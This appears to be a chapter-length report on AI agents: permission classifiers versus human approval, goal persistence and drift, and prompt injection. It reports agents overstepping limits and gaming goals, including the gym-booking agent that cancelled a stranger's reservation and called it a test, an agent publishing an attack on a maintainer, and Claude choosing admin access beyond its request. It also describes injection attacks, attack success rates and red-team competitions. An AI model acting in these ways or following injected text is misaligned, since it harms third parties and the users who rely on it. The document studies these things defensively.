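Anthropic tested people under more tiring conditions. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands did not run. The testers stopped 143 of them, or 13.6%.

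The comparison was with auto mode, in which a separate model, called a classifier, checks Claude's tool calls for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked the step because it went far beyond the request. In the experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

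Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Tiredness or habit is the obvious explanation for the testers' decline, but the later group may also have contained more people who click through prompts quickly, since they reach the fiftieth prompt sooner.

Anthropic's counts suggest that using both the classifier and human testers would have stopped barely more commands than the classifier alone. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. Together they would have stopped 943 of 1,053, or 89.6%. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier also caught, but only 5% of those it missed. The commands the classifier missed may also have been harder for people to recognise, though six cases are too few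 to be sure.

A long run can contain more than one dangerous command. If there are three, and the chance of catching each is independent of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is one minus the chance of catching all three:

- With human review, 1 − 0.136³ ≈ 0.997, or about 99.7% of such runs.
- With the classifier, 1 − 0.89³ ≈ 0.295, or about 30% of such runs.

The reviews are probably not fully independent, because some people read every prompt and others read none, and a classifier that misses a command once will probably miss it again. If every reviewer caught either all three commands or none, the figures would stay at 86.4% and 11%, the same as for a single command. The classifier does far better in both calculations, but a 30% chance of failure would be unacceptable for a company's only copy of its customer records. Both calculations also assume a run with three dangerous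 commands, and most runs presumably contain none.

The experiment's results warrant caution. Anthropic sells the product, and customers can use it more when they don't have to stop for prompts. The company reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no project of their own at risk, and might have been more careful with their own files. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands this one blocked by mistake.

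Anthropic's figures from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm. Separately, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of these attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

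The more important comparison may be between auto mode and no check at all. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already started in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or turned off prompts for shell commands. For these users, auto mode adds a check.

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, although users could keep or choose another setting. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, so people who never write code would also have an automated check instead of approval prompts. OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode called Auto-review.

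The user can still interrupt, and Claude Code returns to asking for manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. This gives the decision back to a person in the sessions where the agent has proposed the most suspicious actions. A user who has seen no prompts for an hour may examine approval requests more closely than one who has just clicked through fifty, but the experiment did not test that.

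In a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions constantly. But he pointed to the 11% of dangerous commands it would have let through and asked for more independent confirmation, particularly for attacks hidden in material the agent reads. He would prefer a practical way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. That would reduce their agency, in Feng and colleagues' sense, without changing their autonomy. An agent with no password for the customer database cannot delete it, whether or not anyone checks its commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to systems that customers rely on.

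## Persistence of goals across steps, obstacles and sessions

An agent that works unsupervised is useful only if it keeps working towards what its user asked for. Goal persistence is **continuing to work towards the same outcome across steps, obstacles, interruptions or sessions**. It is separate from autonomy, since an agent that asks for approval before every step can pursue one goal for a month, and an agent with full automatic approval can lose track of its task within an hour.

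### Four tests

A system is more persistent if it continues after a step succeeds, tries another route after a step fails, resumes after an interruption, or starts work without a new message. The table compares a simple plugin, which makes one call per message, with three other arrangements on these four points.

| Test | Chat assistant without tools | Plugin call | Agent during one run | Always-on assistant |
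|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues after success | No, it stops after replying | No, it reports the result | Yes | Yes |
| Tries another route after failure | Only if the user reports the failure | Usually not, it reports the error | Yes, up to a limit | Yes, up to a limit |
| Resumes after an interruption | If the user returns to the same chat | No, the user has to ask again | If the harness saved its progress | Yes, by design |
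| Starts without a new message | No | No | No | Yes, at a set time or after some event |

If a restaurant has no free tables on Friday, the plugin returns that answer and stops. An agent might check Saturday, look at the restaurant's own website or join a waiting list.

Persistence accounts for much of what agents can achieve and much of the trouble they cause. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), Claude made a major advance on a 167-year-old mathematical problem after 650 failed ideas. The person overseeing the work mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going", so some of the persistence may have come from him. In February 2026, a volunteer who maintains the plotting software matplotlib rejected an agent's code, and the agent published an article attacking him. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), he describes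 the article as an attempt to shame him into accepting the changes.

Passing the fourth test means little on its own. A nightly backup program starts without a message, but if the disk is full, it will fail the same way every night until someone intervenes.

### Where the goal is kept

A model keeps no record of a task from one pass of the agent loop to the next, so the harness has to store the goal and supply it again on each pass. Stein therefore writes that an agent's ability to pursue a complex goal depends on the size of the context window (the most text the model can take in at once), a memory system that carries information from one window to the next, and how well the model chooses its steps, rather than on its tools.

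Suppose a user writes, "Renew my passport before I fly on 12 December, and don't pay for the express service without asking me." The request itself is the most faithful record of this goal, and it stays in the history word for word. But after a few hours it may be two lines among a hundred web pages and emails, and the model can overlook it. In OSWorld 2.0, a test of long computer tasks, agents often lost track of requirements they had received.

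Many agents write a plan. For a passport renewal, it might be to get a photo, fill in the form, pay the fee and post the old passport. A plan is short enough to repeat at every step, and the user can check it, but it leaves out the reasons for the steps. If the passport office's website warns that the standard service takes ten weeks, an agent that only works through the list could complete every item and still get the passport after the user needs it.

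When the history approaches the limit of the context window, a harness can have a model summarize the older part and continue from the summary. For a passport application, the summary might read, "User needs passport by 12 December. Form submitted, fee not paid." This leaves out the user's condition about the express service. If the agent then discovers a ten-week wait and pays for express, it will break an instruction that is no longer in its input. A harness can guard against this by copying the user's original message unchanged into every summary.

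Memory files carry information from one session to the next. They can become outdated, for example if the user moves the flight to January and mentions it only in a conversation that the memory system doesn't record. They can also lead an agent to treat a single choice as a rule. A user who once asked for the cheapest courier to send some forms may not want the same courier for a laptop.

A schedule restarts an agent's work at a set time, and a trigger restarts it when something happens, such as an email arriving. Neowin's *OpenAI launches autonomous Workspace Agents in ChatGPT* describes agents for teams that can run on a schedule, answer requests in the messaging service Slack and continue while the user is away. A schedule needs a stopping condition. Without one, an agent told to look for passport appointments every morning could keep looking for them, and perhaps book one, after the passport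 has arrived.

### From AutoGPT to always-on assistants

AutoGPT, an open-source program from March 2023, ran OpenAI's models in a loop to pursue a goal the user typed in. Li and colleagues call it the first viral demonstration of an autonomous agent.

Dan Neidle, a British tax lawyer, used AutoGPT to look for advisers who were marketing tax avoidance schemes. In a Twitter thread, Neidle (2023) reported that it found some and then decided "entirely on its own" to inform HMRC, the UK tax authority. It spent about half an hour trying to work out how to do this through Twitter's API. Twitter had largely closed that API to outside programs, but the model's training data ended in September 2021, so it had no information about the change.

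AutoGPT's goal persisted across steps and obstacles. It went on to a new step after finding the advisers, and it kept trying when that step failed, although no further attempt could have worked. It is also unclear how independently AutoGPT decided to contact HMRC. Neidle couldn't remember his exact prompt but thought it began by saying that he was investigating tax advisers, which might well suggest reporting them to someone.

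OpenClaw, the always-running assistant that Peter Steinberger released in November 2025, could also pass the other two tests. According to Li and colleagues, he renamed it from Clawdbot to Moltbot on 27 January 2026, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and to OpenClaw two days later. Within four days of the second change, 60,000 people had starred the project on GitHub, and by late April over 360,000 had. Stars indicate interest but don't show how many people used the program. Li and colleagues say it became popular because people without programming skills could install it and give it instructions through familiar messaging apps.

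OpenAI hired Steinberger in February and announced its own always-on agents, called Dots, on 29 September. Each Dot runs on its own cloud computer with a browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps through plugins. Keverenge (2026) writes in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that a Dot can monitor a project and either suggest the next steps or complete them after the user has closed the chat. It also carries context between ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams, so the user can assign a task in one and follow up in another.

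OpenAI had been trying to meet the fourth test for some time. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, a post from the year ChatGPT agent launched, OpenAI executive Simo complained that "most agents still need to be told what to do" and wanted assistants that help without waiting for a prompt. Digital Trends' *OpenAI's Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) gives some of OpenAI's examples. A Dot can start investigating a software bug as soon as someone mentions it in Slack, or notice that an invoice hasn't been sent and prepare it for the user's approval.

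A Dot with no assigned work does what OpenAI calls "proactive research" in the user's connected apps. In this mode it can only read, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* reports that it cannot send messages, change anything in an app or control the browser. Letting a Dot start work on its own but not change anything is a sensible precaution when nobody has specified what the work is for. These descriptions come from OpenAI, and the Dots stumbled a few times during the live demonstration.

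Dots followed Muse, a similar personal agent from Meta. The market research firm Sensor Tower estimated that people downloaded the Muse app about 2.8 million times in its first two weeks. Mint describes both products as working around the clock on errands such as finding bargains, booking restaurants and checking email. Such an errand may last for weeks, and the agent has to remember the goal throughout while reading a lot of unrelated text.

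### How well agents keep to a goal

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart from its original objective. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured it in a stock-trading simulation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Each model managed investments for an invented firm and was instructed to pursue a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The researchers arranged the stocks so that a model could not pursue low emissions and high profits at once.

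The simulation lasted 30 steps, each representing three months. During it, the model received news and emails that favoured the other goal. A model with the emissions goal might read that competitors were earning more, or that the firm's investors were unhappy with its profits. None of these messages directly told it to change its goal.

The drift score compares a model's investments with and without pressure. If a model put 80% of its budget into stocks that suited its goal without pressure and 60% under pressure, its score was 0.2. A score of 1 is the most drift possible. The researchers ran each test from 20 random starting points and averaged the results.

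When the instructions only stated the goal, average scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximize profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimize emissions. Drift fell significantly in every case when models were told that the assigned goal was their "one and only goal" and that they should completely ignore the other. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the hardest setting.

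The high scores may exaggerate how badly the models lost their goals. A human fund manager whose investors kept complaining might reasonably change course too, and the plain instructions gave the models no reason to ignore such complaints.

In another experiment, Arike and colleagues had each model temporarily pursue the opposite goal as a means to its main one, then return to the main goal. All four models drifted more when the temporary phase was longer. A model could also drift by failing to act. For example, it might buy only suitable stocks after switching back but fail to sell the unsuitable ones it already held.

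Newer models do much better on the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with the older GPT-4o mini and seven newer models or variants, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer models all showed essentially no drift over 30 steps of pressure.

The researchers then gave the newer models the history of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had them take over for ten steps. The instructions still stated the original goal, and the pressure to depart from it continued. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had resisted that pressure when starting afresh, but now continued in the wrong direction. Models that reason at length before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. An always-on assistant that resumes from old notes could similarly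 inherit the mistakes in them, which a weaker model may have made.

Some models also kept pursuing an old goal after their instructions changed. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its instructions to require low emissions, without a message announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the extended-reasoning version of Sonnet usually switched. A user who edits an assistant's standing instructions could therefore find it still following the old ones.

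The two studies measure drift differently, so their scores are not comparable. Both rely mainly on one artificial environment. Menon and colleagues tried a second, in which models prioritized emergency room patients, and found that the effect of inheriting another agent's history depended heavily on the setting. The models tested predate GPT-6 Astra, which runs Dots.

### How errors build up

An agent can keep the right goal throughout a run and still fail because one step goes wrong. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, errors are independent and the agent cannot recover from them, a 15-step restaurant booking would succeed about 86% of the time and a 50-step run about 60% (0.99⁵⁰). The table shows success rates for other run lengths and per-step reliabilities.

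| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 60% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Agents that repair their own errors are much more likely to finish long tasks. If an agent that is 99% reliable at each step notices and repairs half of its errors, only 0.5% of its steps leave a lasting mistake, and its chance of completing 50 steps rises to 78%. If it repairs nine errors in ten, the chance is 95%, the same as for an agent that is 99.9% reliable and never repairs anything. Agents in OSWorld 2.0 spent little effort on repairs, so they seem to have room to improve.

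An agent can handle nearly every step correctly and still fail most long tasks. Runs on that test took about 318 steps. By the same calculation, an agent that gets each step right 99.5% of the time and never recovers from an error would complete that many steps about 20% of the time, close to the best agent's score of 20.6%.

Errors in a real run are unlikely to be independent. If an agent records the wrong flight date, every later step that uses the date will also be wrong. Experiments by Menon and colleagues also show that a bad history can change what a model does next. For the same average error rate, this clustering leaves more runs with no errors, but the runs that do go wrong contain many more of them.

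### The gym booking

An agent that keeps its goal and completes its steps can also cause harm. In April 2026 Andrew Bird, who works in the AI industry in Melbourne, asked OpenClaw to get him into a popular Pilates class. He ran it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and had already used it for email, his calendar and restaurant bookings, according to A1.ro's *Un agent AI a spart sistemul unei săli de sport*, a Romanian report based on one by the BBC.

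The agent reported that it had booked Bird into classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. The website showed a limit, but the booking system behind it did not enforce one. Bird was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked about moving up. The agent found that the system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it cancelled the place of the person at the top of the list.

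Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* quotes the message in which the agent told Bird about the cancellation. The agent called it a test and noted that he had moved from fourth to third. Bird asked it to undo the cancellation, but it could not. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* adds that the agent apologized and acknowledged that the other member would have to rejoin at the back of the queue. Bird then had it write to the software's supplier about the flaw.

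The agent moved Bird up the list, as he wanted, so this was not goal drift. Its mistake was to ignore a limit he had not stated, because hardly anyone asking for a gym class would think to add that the assistant must not remove other members. The Australian government's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), cited the case in a notice about specification gaming, in which a system technically achieves an objective through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user intended. Pursuing the stated goal more faithfully would not have helped. Menon and colleagues also warn that agents that resist drift may be harder to correct.

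Axios reports that Bird asked the agent to move him up the list, whereas IBTimes UK and Mint report that he asked whether it could. If he only asked a question, the agent could have told him about the flaw and left the decision to him. The agent cancelled a stranger's real reservation and had no way to reverse it, so calling the cancellation a test doesn't excuse it.

The account depends largely on Bird, who has since deleted his blog post about it without explaining why. In its notice, published the day after ABC News reported the story, the agency does not mention any investigation of its own. It advises people to use agents only for low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access and have a person review their actions. An approval prompt that clearly identified the reservation as someone else's would have given Bird a chance to refuse. The booking company was also at fault, since any member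 with enough technical skill could have exploited the same flaw.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking part in a security test. According to Axios, people set the objective both here and in the gym case, and the agents improvised the means.

### Whether an agent has a goal

We naturally describe Bird's agent as trying to get him into the class. Two philosophical accounts differ on what it would need to really have a goal.

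The more permissive standard comes from Daniel Dennett, who used the term "the intentional stance" for treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He held that the stance is justified when it gives useful predictions. Arike and colleagues adopt it explicitly and make no claims about what happens inside the models. The stance works well for Bird's agent, because someone who treated the agent as trying to move Bird up the list could have predicted that it would look for something to do besides wait.

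In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman argues that an intention, unlike a mere desire, is a commitment to a plan. Someone who intends to fly to Rome on 12 December works out how to get to the airport and turns down a dinner invitation for that evening. They don't reconsider the trip every morning, but would if the airline went bankrupt.

Agents meet some of these conditions, but some also behave like a person who has trouble keeping to their own intentions. Most of the agent loop consists of working out means to an end, and the newer models in the trading simulation held to their goal through 30 steps of pressure. But several models that correctly recognized a change of goal bought the right stocks without selling the old ones that conflicted with it. Qwen3-235B resisted the pressure when it started fresh but drifted under the same kind of pressure after taking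 over from a model that had drifted. It also held on to an old goal after its instructions had changed.

Bratman's account is more useful for deciding how far to trust an agent, because it separates several ways an agent can fail. It does not settle whether anything in the system is committed to the plan. A traveller who loses their diary still intends to go to Rome, but if a harness loses the request, the plan and the memory files, the model has no record of what the user wanted.

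People often use "the agent's goal" to mean three different things. The first is a goal the model is given, such as Bird's goal of getting into the class. The second is a subgoal the model forms, such as cancelling another person's place or, in AutoGPT's case, contacting HMRC. The third is a lasting preference that a model might have from its training and that would show up whatever the task. Clearing the history and memory would remove the first two but not the third, so researchers can look for such a preference by starting fresh runs with different goals.

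The gym case is a single run and is not evidence that Claude has a lasting preference for removing strangers from waiting lists. A subgoal could in theory become permanent, and Arike and colleagues designed their experiment with temporary goals partly to look for early signs of this. Their models drifted both towards profit and towards low emissions, so a fixed preference cannot explain all the drift. The drift away from profit was larger, which might reflect a preference for low emissions or might mean that the emails and articles in favour of low emissions were more persuasive.

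## When text from strangers can trigger actions

A stranger can put instructions in a web page or an email, unlike the emails and news in the trading simulation, which drew models away from their goal without containing any instructions. **Prompt injection is text placed in material a model reads so that the model will treat it as an instruction.** Willison, who coined the term, distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which attackers directly trick a model into misbehaving. In a prompt injection, the user makes an ordinary request and someone else writes the injected instruction.

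### Why a model can take orders from a web page

On each pass of the agent loop, the harness gives the model one long input containing the developer's instructions, the user's request and everything the tools have returned. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) points out that models are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language, but they can't reliably judge an instruction's importance by where it came from. The harness can label a passage as a web page, but the label is just more text for the model to consider.

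The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text that a visitor typed into a form as part of a command. Programmers can prevent that by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Language models have no equally firm separation between instructions and other text. Training can make a model much less likely to follow instructions on a web page, but it doesn't guarantee that it never will.

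An agent can't simply ignore every instruction it reads, either. If a form asks for the day before the month, the agent should comply. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, had 16 models check web pages for injections, with a harmless copy of each attacked page for comparison. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score of these models but wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of the harmless pages. An agent that stopped at every such warning would halt about seven times while reading 50 harmless pages. A small detector that the researchers trained for the purpose raised far fewer false alarms, between 1.4% and 7.4%. (Several of the researchers work for Perplexity, which makes a browser agent.)

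### One sentence in three arrangements

Suppose someone wants to know which nearby restaurant has the best reviews. One review contains instructions for any AI assistant reading it to recommend a restaurant called the Lighthouse, book a table for ten there and email the reviewer the user's contacts. Suppose also that the model follows these instructions, which current models usually don't.

If the user pastes the reviews into a chat assistant without tools, the result is a bad recommendation. The user can still read the other reviews or notice that the answer is oddly enthusiastic. The assistant can't act on its recommendation, so the user still decides whether to go to the Lighthouse.

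An assistant with a booking plugin can also call the plugin's booking function. Unless the harness blocks the call or asks for confirmation, the restaurant will hold a table for ten in the user's name. The user's contacts are safe because the plugin has no function for reading them or sending email.

A browser agent in the user's own Chrome can try to follow every instruction in the review. It can book the table, open the signed-in email account, find the contacts and write the message. Each click would be normal in some other task, and each new page gives the model what it needs for the next step. The agent's final answer might omit these actions and mention only that the Lighthouse has excellent reviews.

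The model is equally likely to follow malicious instructions in all three cases, but the harm grows with what it can do. Developers can therefore make the model less likely to follow such instructions, or limit the actions it can take if it follows them.

### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison argues that an attacker can steal data through an agent when the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate externally. All three are necessary because the attacker needs something to steal, a way to give the agent instructions, and a way to get the data out.

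The last condition is easier to meet than it sounds. According to Willison, any tool that can request a web address, load an image or offer the user a link meets it, because the address can contain the stolen data. Even a chat assistant could leak part of a conversation if its window loads images from addresses the model writes.

Plugins that are harmless separately can make an attack possible together. One that reads web pages has no access to secrets, one that reads the user's private notes never sees strangers' text, and one that posts to a public forum posts only what the user wants. If the user switches on all three, the model can follow an instruction on a web page to open the notes and post them. Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner observed in *LLM Platform Security* that ChatGPT's 2023 plugins allowed this because they all ran in the context of the same conversation. Rehberger's demonstration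 in May 2023 needed only two plugins, because the one that loaded the hostile page could also send data out afterwards by requesting a web address.

According to Willison, researchers reported many flaws of this kind in companies' products, and the companies promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. They can't do this for combinations of tools that users assemble themselves, a practice that MCP encourages.

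A single connection can also be enough. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which could read both private code and public reports that anyone can file, and could also publish proposed changes. An email account has a similar mix because strangers can write to it, it holds private messages, and an agent can send new ones from it.

A browser signed in to the user's accounts meets all three conditions even without plugins. It reads pages written by strangers, can open the user's mail, and could send data out through any address it visits.

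### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's idea into a rule for developers. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A.** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B.** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C.** It can change something or communicate externally.

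An agent that needs all three properties should not work unsupervised. A person should approve its actions, or the developer should have another reliable way to check them. Property C is broader than Willison's third condition because it covers booking the unwanted table for ten as well as stealing the contacts.

Meta's main example is an email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to forward the user's private mail. The developer could let it read messages only from trusted senders, which removes A (untrusted input), or run it in a test environment with no real mail, which removes B (access to private data). To limit C (changing things or communicating externally), the developer could let it write only to trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft. Every option makes the assistant less useful. If it ignores strangers, for instance, it will miss an enquiry from a new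 customer.

For web research, Meta suggests a browser with no saved logins and little private information beyond the user's request. In July 2026, OpenAI similarly advised using its cloud browser only on public sites without sign-in. An agent's access can also change during a session. It might search the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. Any hostile text it picked up would still be in its input, but the agent could no longer send out what it found in those systems.

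People use an agent in their own Chrome largely because they are already logged in to their accounts there, so the agent normally has all three properties. The rule then depends on human supervision, but Anthropic's paid testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning.

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) objected that the rule treats the combination of A and C as safe. An agent with no private data can still do harm if it reads strangers' text and can change things, for example by following the review's instruction to book a table for ten under an invented name. Willison admitted that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity. The objection is right, though Meta claims only that the rule prevents the most serious consequences of prompt injection. The rule works better as a minimum requirement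 than as proof that a design is safe.

### What testers found in 2023

Before OpenAI released plugins, testers found that plugins without safeguards could carry out elaborate prompt injections, send spam or scam emails, and get around safety restrictions. OpenAI reported these findings in its launch post and cited them as one reason for the gradual release, but it didn't say how often these abuses succeeded.

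Iqbal and colleagues examined 268 plugins that were in OpenAI's store on 6 June 2023. They read each plugin's manifest and API description, then installed and tried the ones that looked risky. They found 27 plugins with features that could help someone take over a user's account, 35 that could harvest user data and six that could take control of the ChatGPT session. They did not claim that the developers were malicious, and some of the risks could have come from bugs or careless design.

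The AMZPRO plugin helped people write product descriptions for Amazon. Its description for the model included an instruction to reply only in English. While the plugin was on, ChatGPT answered in English even when the user wrote in another language and asked for something unrelated. The effect was trivial, but it showed that a tool's description can act as an injection before anyone uses the tool.

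In another test, the researchers typed a server password into a conversation for one plugin to use, then asked a second plugin, PDF Exporter, to save the conversation. ChatGPT sent the whole conversation, including the password, to PDF Exporter's developer, even though no hostile instruction was involved. OpenAI told the researchers that their findings did not pose a security risk to the platform, but they disagreed.

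### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

By 2026 testers could report attack success rates for whole agents. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to compare Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex, using the latest public versions as of 17 July. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, which it kept from Anthropic, and ran each one 10 times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

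| Model | Permission setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% for each model |
| Anthropic's latest models | Permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex Full Access | 19.03% |

The Claude models rarely followed the injections even without auto mode, so most of the resistance in this test came from the models themselves, not auto mode. Automated review made a larger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose failures fell from about 137 of 720 attempts to 42.

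Even with zero successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate could be above zero. If the attempts were independent, it could be as high as about 0.4%, at the usual 95% confidence level. But ten runs of the same scenario will often turn out alike. If they always did, the test would contain only 72 separate results, and the true rate could be as high as about 4%.

The attacks had also been tuned on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the comparison, so none were developed specifically against the models being tested. A determined attacker would practise on the current product. The effect on the comparison is hard to predict, because attacks tuned on one Claude model might work better on its successors, but Anthropic may also have trained those successors to resist the kinds of attack that worked on the older model.

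Both products used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, so the test did not cover the safeguards in the companies' own Chrome extensions. Anthropic therefore says the results measure the models more than the complete products. After the test, OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review, which could change its score.

Willison doubted that any version of auto mode could catch an attack in which a software package's ordinary-looking setup instructions include a command for the agent to run a second, malicious package. Developers routinely follow instructions like these, so neither the agent nor the classifier could easily recognise the attack from the command alone.

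### What other tests found in 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test, a competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. The security company Gray Swan AI ran it with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies, whose staff helped write the paper. An attack normally counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and its final answer showed no sign of it.

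All 13 models failed at least some of the time. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks worked in 4.8% of attempts on agents with specialised tools, 3.1% on agents that used a screen, mouse and keyboard, and 2.5% on coding agents. A browser-like interface therefore did not make models easier to fool on average, although Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 16.2% of the screen-based attempts. (Three models that could not read images took no part in the screen-based scenarios, so the averages cover slightly different groups.)

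Participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages a real attacker would rarely have. But even if few attempts succeed, an agent can be vulnerable in many scenarios. Participants found at least one successful attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios.

Dziemian and colleagues then took attacks that had succeeded against one model and tried them on others. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model, while those that had beaten weaker models seldom worked on the strongest. This may explain why GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in the Trajectory Labs test, since attacks good enough to beat a robust Claude model may transfer well to other companies' models. It doesn't explain why the attacks in that test failed so completely on newer Claude models.

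Injections succeed much more often when attackers can revise them. Chen and colleagues collected injections from real web pages and tried them on seven models acting as agents. The unchanged injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. The researchers then had an automated attacker use each failure to rewrite the text, with up to 64 attempts per task. The success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five models.

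Some of this increase comes from having more attempts. An attack with a 1% chance of working each time has about a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 independent attempts. Attackers don't normally see a stranger's agent fail, but they can practise on their own copy of the same product. The tests also took place in a sealed environment rather than in the companies' finished browsers, which may have further defences.

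Differences in method help explain why other results seem to conflict. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports no successes for handmade browser attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, after excluding a faulty banking task, but the result rests on only 16 attack runs per model. *INFUSE* (2026), a broader test of several model families, classed 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised when a language model judged them, and 15.4% under a simpler automatic check. A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker had, whether the attacker could revise the text, and what counted as success.

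Gray Swan has since repeated its competition several times, most recently in August 2026. It is also running a public contest with prizes for prompt injections that work on production agent harnesses, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The contest should help fill a gap in the Trajectory Labs evaluation, which did not test the makers' own browser safeguards.

### Whether caution in chat carries over to action

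Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but a model that would refuse to write a fraudulent email might still send one as part of a longer task. Two tests from 2024, BrowserART for browser agents and AgentHarm for agents with other tools, measured how agents respond when the user asks for something harmful. The behavior of that year's models is a poor guide to how current ones behave.

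A model can recognise a prompt injection when asked about it and still follow it while working on a task. Chen and colleagues tested 15 models on pages containing injections. They asked each model whether a page contained an injection and, separately, gave it a task to complete using the same page. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during the task, it had correctly flagged the page when asked. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about 20% of pages, compared with 2% for GPT-5.5.

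The 20% figure includes any answer or tool call that a judging model counted as following the injection, so it is not a rate of successful theft or damage. In the stricter test with goals, the original injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 on about 2% of tasks. Still, the comparison shows that knowing what an attack looks like is not enough. A harness could use that knowledge better by having a separate model call inspect each page before the agent reads it, though this would cause false alarms.

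Models seem to resist attacks on their actions better than attacks on their answers. After revision, attacks that only needed to change Claude Sonnet 5's answer succeeded 41% of the time, while those that needed to change something in an application succeeded 8% of the time. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 81% and 29%, and the other five models showed smaller gaps in the same direction. Training may have made the models less likely to take harmful actions. Changing an application may also be harder, because the agent has to make the right tool calls as well as accept the text.

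Models that resist an injection seem mostly to ignore it and carry on with the task rather than explicitly refuse. In *INFUSE*, about 80% of attacked runs were not compromised, but no model refused in more than 1% of runs. The user gets the work done but may not know that somebody tried to attack their agent.

### Whose requests an agent obeys

An assistant with its own email address has a harder problem than one reading restaurant reviews, because it should grant some requests from strangers. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Agents of Chaos*, using six OpenClaw agents over two weeks. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an openly available model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had a separate virtual computer, an email account, a place in a Discord group chat, and an owner who set it up and controlled its permissions. The agents could run any command and edit the files containing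 their own instructions.

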